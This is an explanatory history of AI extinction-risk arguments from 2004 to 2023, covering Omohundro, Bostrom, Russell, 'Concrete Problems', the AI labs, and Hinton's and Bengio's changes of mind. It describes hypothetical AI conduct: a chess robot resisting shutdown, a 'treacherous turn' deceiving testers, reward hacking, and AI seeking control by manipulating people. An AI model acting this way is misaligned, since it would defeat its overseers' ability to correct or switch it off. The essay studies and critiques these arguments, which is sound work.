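In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI's goal should be to carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would grant the wish people would have made on reflection, not the one they first expressed. But the proposal leaves a great deal open, including how much people would have to agree before the AI acted.

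Yudkowsky's account of these events comes from essays he wrote years later to teach readers how to think, and he warns that he doesn't trust his memory of the details. He deserves some credit for publicly changing his mind about his own organisation's purpose, though he kept the organisation, which took up the opposite task. His change of mind didn't come from any discovery about real AI systems, and the programs of 2003 gave him no evidence about superintelligence.

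A community grew up around the institute. Many members had met on the extropians mailing list, which enthusiasts for radical technology had started in 1991. In 2006 the investor Peter Thiel gave the institute $100,000, and it began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. From that year Yudkowsky wrote almost daily about reasoning and AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog associated with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum for what Asterisk's *Rat Traps* calls "applied rationality". He hoped people who learned to avoid common errors of thought would take the problem more seriously. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and another technology entrepreneur, Jaan Tallinn, as the key funders of AI safety in these years.

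The community disagreed about how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. Hanson, who had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist, argued in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that any such explosion would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected.

Sympathetic outsiders weren't always convinced either. In June 2010 a writer for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) thought that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the institute was a good place to give money. AI researchers had less reason to listen, since the institute had published very little in peer-reviewed venues and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. None of this bears on whether Yudkowsky was right, but a busy professor might reasonably have chosen to read other work first.

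### Omohundro's chess robot

In March 2008 Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk in Memphis on the reasoning behind his list of drives, with a chess robot as his example. According to Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a powerful enough robot would act "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its makers designed it very carefully. The steps are these:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It doesn't matter what the goal is, or whether the system runs on neural networks or logical rules.
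2. Better software helps with almost any goal, and the benefit lasts for the rest of the system's existence. So the system will try to improve itself, and will treat any barrier as a problem to solve.
3. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. A system that improves itself will remove such faults until it ranks all outcomes on one consistent scale, which economists call a *utility function*.
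4. The system will protect this scale from change. If somebody turned a book-loving machine into a book-burner, the result would be terrible by the standards that the machine has now.
5. A machine that is switched off achieves nothing, so it will protect itself.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, so it will try to acquire them, and it has no automatic reason to care whom it hurts.

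To illustrate the fifth step, suppose a robot gets one point for each game it wins and expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on. Its owner reaches for the plug. If the robot lets him pull it, it gets no more points. If it has a one in ten chance of stopping him, trying gets it 100 more points on average. What the owner wants is not part of its goal, so it tries to stop him, even if it has no fear of death.

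The owner could subtract 200 points whenever the robot resists. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the robot would then give in, because on average it would lose more points by resisting than it gained. But it would still resist whenever its chance of success was better than one in five. A more capable robot would have better chances, so a penalty that worked on one model might fail on the next.

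The third step is open to doubt. As Burden and colleagues point out, people don't obviously maximise any utility function, so a mind can be generally intelligent without doing so. But the argument can hold even for a machine with quite inconsistent preferences, since it could still want to stay switched on. Omohundro did not think the drives were inevitable, and in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, he called them "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

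A common objection is that no real chess program behaves like this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within its *search space*, the set of possibilities its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess positions. Guarding the plug is not a legal move, so the program can't consider it, and more computing power will only make it better at chess.

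This objection is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's choice of example makes his argument look weaker than it was. But he was describing a system that acts in the world and predicts the effects of its actions, including effects on itself. Its search could include its own off switch. So the objection shows that skill at chess isn't enough to make a machine dangerous, and that the danger depends on what the machine can represent and do. It is no reason to think that agents built to act freely in the world would be safe.

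Omohundro had expected people to agree that there was a problem and start looking for safe designs. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea, but people in some audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

### The AAAI panel

AAAI, the field's main professional body, took up the subject in the same year. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then its president, set up the panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Besides Ng, Mitchell and Thrun, the panel included the AI researchers Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich, Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso, as well as Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Vinge, Kurzweil, Omohundro and Yudkowsky were not on AAAI's list of participants.

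The members talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for experiments that recombined DNA. But Horvitz and Selman pointed out that the biologists had faced an urgent problem and had paused some of their research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

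One subgroup considered the extreme scenarios. It saw hopes of utopia and fears of catastrophe as versions of the same mistake, and complained that futurists and novelists dwelt on both while neglecting what AI could actually do. The panel was sceptical of these scenarios but did not dismiss them entirely. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and work out how likely the different kinds were, and the panel agreed that better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

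The other two subgroups dealt with nearer problems, and much of their work is still relevant. One looked at privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, and criminals or hostile governments who might use AI to write malware or to study individuals and then attack them. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had yet done this. The other asked who should be liable when an autonomous system does costly damage, and how machines that simulated feelings would affect the people who dealt with them.

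The panel's treatment of the extreme scenarios is harder to assess, because the interim report gives almost no argument for thinking them unlikely. The chairs mention "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" but don't say what it was. The closest they come is the remark about disappointing progress, which is a reason to expect superhuman machines later but doesn't suggest they would be safe.

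In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency. He said the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Horvitz continued to pursue the subject. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the study, a Stanford project to review the effects of AI every few years for a century, had its origins in the AAAI panel.

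## How did the worry enter academic AI between 2010 and 2021?

In 2009 the AAAI panel could cite AI's slow progress as a reason for calm, but within a few years progress had sped up. At about the same time, a philosopher and a leading computer scientist restated the old worry in forms that academics could debate.

### Deep learning starts to work

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in the main image-recognition contest. Programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. It had learned which visual features to look for from over a million labelled photographs, while most of its rivals used features designed by hand.

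That autumn David Krueger, a recent graduate who was considering giving up a career in music, watched Hinton's online course on neural networks. In *Diary of a Doomer*, his 2026 memoir, he recalls that he had expected "Real AI" to take at least a century. After the course, a couple of decades seemed more likely, which alarmed him. He decided to join a deep learning group largely because he was worried about human extinction.

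In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Go is a hard case of Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means checking nearly 4 billion positions, compared with 810,000 in chess. AlphaGo narrowed the search because it had learned, from human games and from playing itself, which moves were worth considering. In the second game it made a move that several expert commentators thought was a mistake, but that helped it win.

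Neither program was dangerous, and neither had much bearing on whether machines would resist correction. But it had become harder to say that machines would never be capable enough for the question to matter.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had been active on the extropians mailing list in the 1990s, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) was dense but became a best-seller. Many of its ideas were not new, but Khatchadourian (2015), in the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention*, credited Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas".

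Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that worked through the book chapter by chapter, sets out his main argument roughly like this:

1. The first superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it. Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the *orthogonality thesis*, so we can't assume that a very clever machine would be kind.
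3. Almost any final goal gives a machine reason to acquire more resources.
4. People are made of useful atoms, and they need many other resources to survive.
5. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that kill us all.

The second step is the lesson Yudkowsky had drawn when he changed his mind, and the third is Omohundro's. Bostrom connected them, but the conclusion is only that a superintelligence *could* have reason to kill us. To show that it probably would, he also had to argue that it would be hard to give a machine the right goal, and he spends much of the book on this.

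Bostrom argued that a machine's good behavior in a closed test environment would not prove it safe to release. A hostile machine clever enough to understand the test would behave well in order to be released. He called its later change of behavior a *treacherous turn*. A machine could also make this turn without having planned it from the start. One that aims to please its sponsor might serve him well for years, then work out that it could please him more by turning him into a "grinning idiot", and hide the idea until he could no longer stop it.

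Philosophical Disquisitions objected that, on this view, no amount of testing could reassure us, because a treacherous machine would also behave well, and that for all we know a dangerous machine already exists and is waiting to act.

How serious this is depends on how well the machine can pretend. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a machine is treacherous. If a treacherous machine never slips up, passing a thousand tests should leave our estimate at 20%. But if it has an even chance of giving itself away in each test, passing three tests lowers our estimate to about 3%. Bostrom's argument is strongest if machines go quickly from being too simple to deceive anyone to being too good at it to get caught. If they improve slowly, people should catch some machines that are still bad at deception first.

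### Russell and the fixed objective

Stuart Russell was much harder to dismiss as an outsider. He was a Berkeley professor and had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig of Google. From about 2013 he argued that the danger lay in the field's usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can.

In the textbook's simple example, a robot vacuum cleaner that should clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor, clean up the same dirt, and repeat. This is only annoying, and the owner can replace the vacuum cleaner. But a more capable machine will find more ways to satisfy its stated objective without doing what people intended. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, Russell added that a machine will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme. A driverless taxi whose only objective is to reach the airport quickly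 could drive in a way that makes the passenger sick.

Wiener made this point in 1960, and Russell credited him for it. Russell mostly changed the setting. His version doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a decisive strategic advantage, and it describes a fault in something AI researchers did every day.

His remedy was to build machines that aim to give people what they want but are unsure what that is. Russell and three colleagues made this precise in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which describes a game between a human and a robot. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a set of numbers, θ, that represents what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has reason to learn it by watching what the human does, and the human has reason to teach the robot.

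Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth minus 20. If it goes ahead, the owner gains 4 points on average. If it first gives him a chance to switch it off, and he knows what he wants, the average rises to 8, because he will stop it only when the action is bad. Omohundro's chess robot had no such reason to let anyone switch it off, because it was sure of its goal.

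The weak point is the owner's judgment. If he makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, letting him decide is worth only 3.2 points, and the robot does better by ignoring him. People are often wrong about what is good for them, and a much cleverer machine might notice this. A robot that has become certain of what its owner wants also gains nothing by asking him.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gave a much faster way to solve such games and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the solutions, the human taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching. But the games were still small, and they represented the human's wishes as a short list of numbers, which could not capture what a real person wants.

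### The open letter and the Asilomar principles

The cosmologist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. On the first weekend of 2015, with money from Jaan Tallinn, it gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. No journalists attended. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell, Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind among the organisers. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks, and Vinge and Yudkowsky, neither of whom had been on AAAI's panel, joined the discussion.

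The open letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mild and four paragraphs long. It says that AI might help to end disease and poverty, that researchers should find out how to avoid "potential pitfalls", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't say what the pitfalls are. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total number of signatories later passed 8,000.

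Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the letter. So did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought fears of AI were unfair to the field. Tegmark found common ground between people like Etzioni and people who feared extinction by leaving out what they disagreed about. A signature is therefore almost no evidence that the signer was afraid of AI.

The letter came with a longer, bolder document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The first half covers jobs, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. In the second half, they discuss AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, and warn that a system choosing the best way to finish a task "would rationally avoid" being switched off. They come closest to raising extinction when they quote the Stanford study that Horvitz started,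 on whether superintelligent systems might "threaten humanity".

Russell and colleagues argued that such systems need not be likely to justify some research, just as people insure their homes against fires that probably won't happen. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They used the insurance argument only to support a modest budget, and it is a good argument for that, but it can't be used to work out how much to spend or whether to slow down AI development.

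Krueger, by then a master's student in Montreal, complained to his colleagues that the document lacked urgency. He thought this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support".

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another meeting, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. It produced 23 principles. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a list from existing reports, revised it after surveying participants, let small groups rewrite it at the meeting, and kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Most deal with matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and responsibility. The fifth is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

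The twenty-first of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) goes further than the 2015 letter. It calls for planning and mitigation of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Existential risks include extinction, though the principle doesn't use that word. But someone who thought the expected impact was nearly zero could still honestly sign it.

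Some signatories were uneasy anyway. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming any upper limit on what AI could do, because he thought scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions. But he worried that it hinted at an immediate danger from superhuman AI and would distract people from job losses and terrorism.

### "Concrete Problems"

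In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make safety a normal part of machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", by which they meant harm that designers cause without intending it. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
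- **Reward hacking.** Its reward is for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should keep a stray phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

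Even protecting the vase is difficult, because the designers could subtract points for breaking it but can't list everything else the robot shouldn't break. They might penalise any change to the room instead, but then the robot would try to stop other people from changing it too. They might compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is a bad choice when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered cooperative games of Russell's kind and judged them far from practical use.

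"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) deliberately set superintelligence aside. Its introduction doesn't mention extinction, and argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, since doing so can lead to vague speculation. This let people who thought Bostrom was talking nonsense work on some of the same problems as people who thought he was right. It also left open whether a fix that works for an office robot would work on a machine that can deceive its testers.

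By 2020 some researchers no longer felt the need for such tact. Krueger and Andrew Critch put the word "existential" in the title of a technical agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They noted that many of its proposals could count as ways of pursuing the priorities of 2015.

### How the field resisted

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel and by 2015 was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. He said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

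Ng's joke about Mars is a fair reply to anyone who thinks killer robots are imminent. But Mars would fill up slowly, and the colonists could see it coming. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a World Economic Forum article by two advocates of safety research, had already answered the general claim that it is too early to worry. Its writers expected smarter-than-human machines to come later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making them safe would probably take several decades, so it made sense to start early. The disagreement is about how long the safety work will take and how much warning people will get, and Ng's comparison doesn't help settle either question.

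In Marginal Revolution's collection of researchers' opinions, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Etzioni objected that the fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program plays brilliantly but does nothing until someone starts a game. He was right that the two are different, but autonomy is useful and companies will pay for it. Amodei and colleagues listed growing autonomy among their reasons for expecting accidents to matter more.

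The three founders of deep learning weren't worried either, though their reasons differed. Bengio was one of Krueger's supervisors in Montreal, and Krueger remembers him attributing the fears to people who "read too much science fiction" and arguing that whales have bigger brains than we do but aren't superintelligent. LeCun argued that the desire to dominate came from evolution, which machines haven't gone through. Russell answered, much as Omohundro had, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun thought engineers would have to be very stupid not to put safeguards into the objective and add more as problems came up.

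In 2015 Khatchadourian heard Hinton tell Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". Hinton thought governments would use it to terrorise people, and he observed that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So he already accepted much of the argument for worry, but relied on human-level AI being decades away. He and Bengio reversed their public positions in 2023.

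In September 2016 Etzioni published a poll in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AAAI had sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them replied:

| Answer | Share |
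|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that over 90% of the fellows saw no threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell indignantly pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll hadn't asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, though he was one of the field's best-known worriers. The headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and Bostrom had never claimed that it was close.

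They were plainly right on the main point. People can be afraid now of something they expect in 40 years, as many are of climate change. Their argument was weaker when they cited Bostrom's survey against Etzioni's. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity, but only 29 of the 100 he approached had answered, and "badly" covered much more than extinction. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear.

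### One student's account

Krueger's memoir describes how this felt inside a machine-learning department. When he arrived in Montreal in 2013, he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. Mostly, they hadn't really thought about it. One evening over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

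After Bostrom's book came out, Bengio sent the lab's mailing list an article criticising the 2015 letter. Krueger disagreed, and the argument ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger believes that most researchers discussed the danger only because the publicity forced them to defend themselves. He recalls that by about 2016 the mockery had largely given way to politeness. When he told people at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision.

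This is one person's account, written more than ten years later, and Krueger thinks events have proved him right. It mostly concerns one laboratory, and Bengio might tell the whale story differently. The best evidence in it is the email from the time, which Krueger reproduces at length. The email shows that a student could openly contradict a famous supervisor on this subject and have a long argument about it, which is a better reception than Krueger's summary of being "openly mocked" suggests.

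### The companies that fear helped to found

Some of the people who took the danger most seriously decided to build the technology themselves. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, had just started an AI company when he gave an interview on LessWrong in 2011. He named AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. Asked how likely humans were to go extinct within a year of its arrival if nobody had worked out how to make it safe, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

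Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build general intelligence and use it to solve other problems, and Legg thought that safety had to be part of the work. Thiel and Tallinn were among the first investors. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to agree to an ethics board.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk to say that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. In December they and several others, including Sutskever, announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory meant to benefit humanity rather than investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed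 concern about a race that left no time for safety, and promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival came close to AGI first. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Dario Amodei, whose name came first on "Concrete Problems", had become OpenAI's head of research. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, including Chris Olah, because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment.

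Critics object that each of these companies sped up the race its founders feared. DeepMind's success helped lead to OpenAI's founding, and OpenAI trained many of the people who left to start Anthropic. Each new company also competed for researchers, chips and money, and gave the others a reason to hurry. Altman has said that Yudkowsky may have done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it.

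The founders usually reply that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so it is better for careful people to be among the leading developers, where they can study the most capable models, show that safety methods work, and influence rivals and governments. Anthropic has made this argument openly and calls its strategy a bet.

Whether the bet is a good one depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the only company in the field has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company, with a 10% chance, enters, and the two are equally likely to reach superintelligence first. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both companies rush and raises their risks by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk is 22.5%, and the careful company has made things worse by entering. The founders have had an obvious interest in believing that their entry lowers the risk. They may still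 be right, but that interest is a reason to want better evidence than their own confidence, particularly since every new competitor can give the same justification.

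## Why did leading deep-learning scientists change their minds in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Until then, none of the three founders of deep learning had publicly treated human extinction as a pressing problem, but by the end of May 2023 two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had done so. Both explained at length what they had believed, what surprised them, and which part of the argument they changed their minds about.

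### Hinton leaves Google

For decades, Hinton thought neural networks might succeed only after his death, about a century away. Rothman (2023) reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that when Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its world-destroying computer was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising. He also long believed that computer models were less powerful than brains.

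Hinton became more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. He had thought of declining an interview with the sentence "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. One joke is a small test, and the model needed a hint, but he had just made up the joke, so ChatGPT probably wasn't repeating an explanation from its training data.

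Hinton told Google in March that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and the *New York Times* broke the news on 1 May. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason. He also wanted to discuss safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said, according to Taylor (2023) in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*. He wasn't leaving to expose wrongdoing at Google, which he called "very responsible". He said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

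Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until Google forced her out, was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken up during his ten years there. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune, that he was skipping over discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off". Her complaint about his priorities is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the danger he described was real.

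### The weight-sharing argument

Hinton's technical reason for changing his mind came from his last few years at Google, when he was trying to build AI on chips that worked more like brains. An ordinary neural network stores its *weights*, the strengths of its connections, as numbers that anyone can copy, whereas in a brain the strengths are part of the physical connections. Hinton hoped that brain-like chips would need thirty watts instead of a megawatt. He called the approach "mortal computing" because whatever a chip had learned would die with it. But he came to think, regretfully, that ordinary, "immortal" computers might be more powerful.

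He explained why in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May. His summary, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), gives an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Many computers can run identical copies of one digital network.
2. Each copy can study different data and calculate how its weights should change.
3. The computers can average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy learns from data that only the others saw.
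4. Brains can't do this. No two have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head, and people have to teach each other through words and examples.
5. So large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than us.

A single connection might have a strength of 0.50. One copy of the network processes medical papers and calculates that the strength should rise by 0.04. Another processes court judgments and calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The average change is a rise of 0.01, so both copies now use 0.51. If the computers do this repeatedly for every connection, both copies gain some knowledge of medicine and law, though each has processed texts from only one of those fields.

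Copies of a neural network can share what they learn much faster than people can. People transmit about 39 bits of information per second when they speak, a figure Bengio uses to explain Hinton's point in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Hinton says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. A person would have to talk nonstop for over 800 years to transmit that much, while a data link that carries 100 billion bits per second would take ten seconds.

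But a trillion bits of weight changes contain less than a trillion bits of useful knowledge, because most of them are tiny adjustments. A person can share something as useful as the fact that a mushroom is poisonous in about two seconds. In the summary of his later *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton claims that digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", which is much less than the ratio of the raw speeds. People also have books, which let one person teach millions, though each reader still has to read them.

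The argument has other limits:

- It describes training. Hinton said that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it, but the chatbots of 2023 didn't change their weights while they talked to users.
- Sharing may partly make up for slow learning. Yann LeCun, the third founder of deep learning, pointed out to Rothman that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while companies needed hundreds of thousands of hours of training for their self-driving cars. A thousand slow students who pool their notes may or may not beat one quick student.
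- It wasn't new in 2023. Engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for years, so the argument can't by itself explain why Hinton became alarmed when he did.

Most importantly, the argument is about how much machines can know, not what they will do. A machine could know more than all of us and still be perfectly obedient. To get from superior knowledge to danger, Hinton relied on instrumental convergence. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he predicted that someone will sooner or later give AI systems the ability to create their own sub-goals, and that the systems will quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". He added that the systems wouldn't need robot bodies, because they would have read Machiavelli and could manipulate people into acting for them. Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Hinton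 offered little new evidence for it.

### Bengio stops looking the other way

Bengio had heard the case for worry many times, including from his student David Krueger. In his August 2023 essay, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood intellectually why a superhuman machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but he hadn't "fully digested what it meant emotionally". He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

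One reason was that he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current systems, which would make it difficult to design safety measures in advance. And he believed that deep learning lacked the slow, deliberate reasoning that people use for a hard sum, which psychologists call *system 2*, and he had spent years trying to add it.

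When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it usually did. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, though he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. If scale alone could do that, the missing piece might be smaller than he had supposed, and he was already working on a way to supply it. His new estimate for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. (In Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the old estimate is 20 to 100 years, which is rather less of a change.)

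Bengio's worries grew in stages. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that there had been "an unexpected acceleration" and that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. But his main fears then were disinformation, concentrated power and people with bad intentions. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and thought people should not neglect present harms to focus on distant and uncertain ones.

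By August he was also worried about losing control of AI. Programmers had built Auto-GPT around OpenAI's models, showing that it was easy to turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. He had also read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

Bengio tried to explain why he had taken so long to change his mind. He had built his career and his sense of himself around the idea that his work was good for the world. It is painful to think that you may have contributed to something terrible, so people brush the thought aside or comfort themselves with reassuring arguments. He said he had been "somehow looking the other way". In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He also said he often thought about his grandson, who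 was 20 months old.

Bengio's account of why he neglected the argument is candid and plausible, but it doesn't show that the argument is correct. Love for a grandchild can also bias a person's judgment toward fear. Bengio conceded that he was probably still biased, and asked people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

### Hofstadter and LeCun

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds could arise from mindless parts. He had long been one of the best-known sceptics of modern AI. In 2018 he wrote about how little Google's translation program understood, and in 2022 he reported that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave serious answers to nonsensical questions.

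*Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023) reports that in mid-2023 Douglas Hofstadter called AI's progress "terrifying" and said he hated it and thought about it almost constantly. He had expected machines to overtake people only in the far future, if at all, and he was shaken that such simple systems could do so much. He thought it conceivable that they would destroy us. But much of his distress was about humans becoming insignificant beside minds we couldn't understand, so he is a weaker example than Hinton or Bengio of a scientist who came to fear extinction. He had already told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him, because it might show that human creativity was shallower than he had believed.

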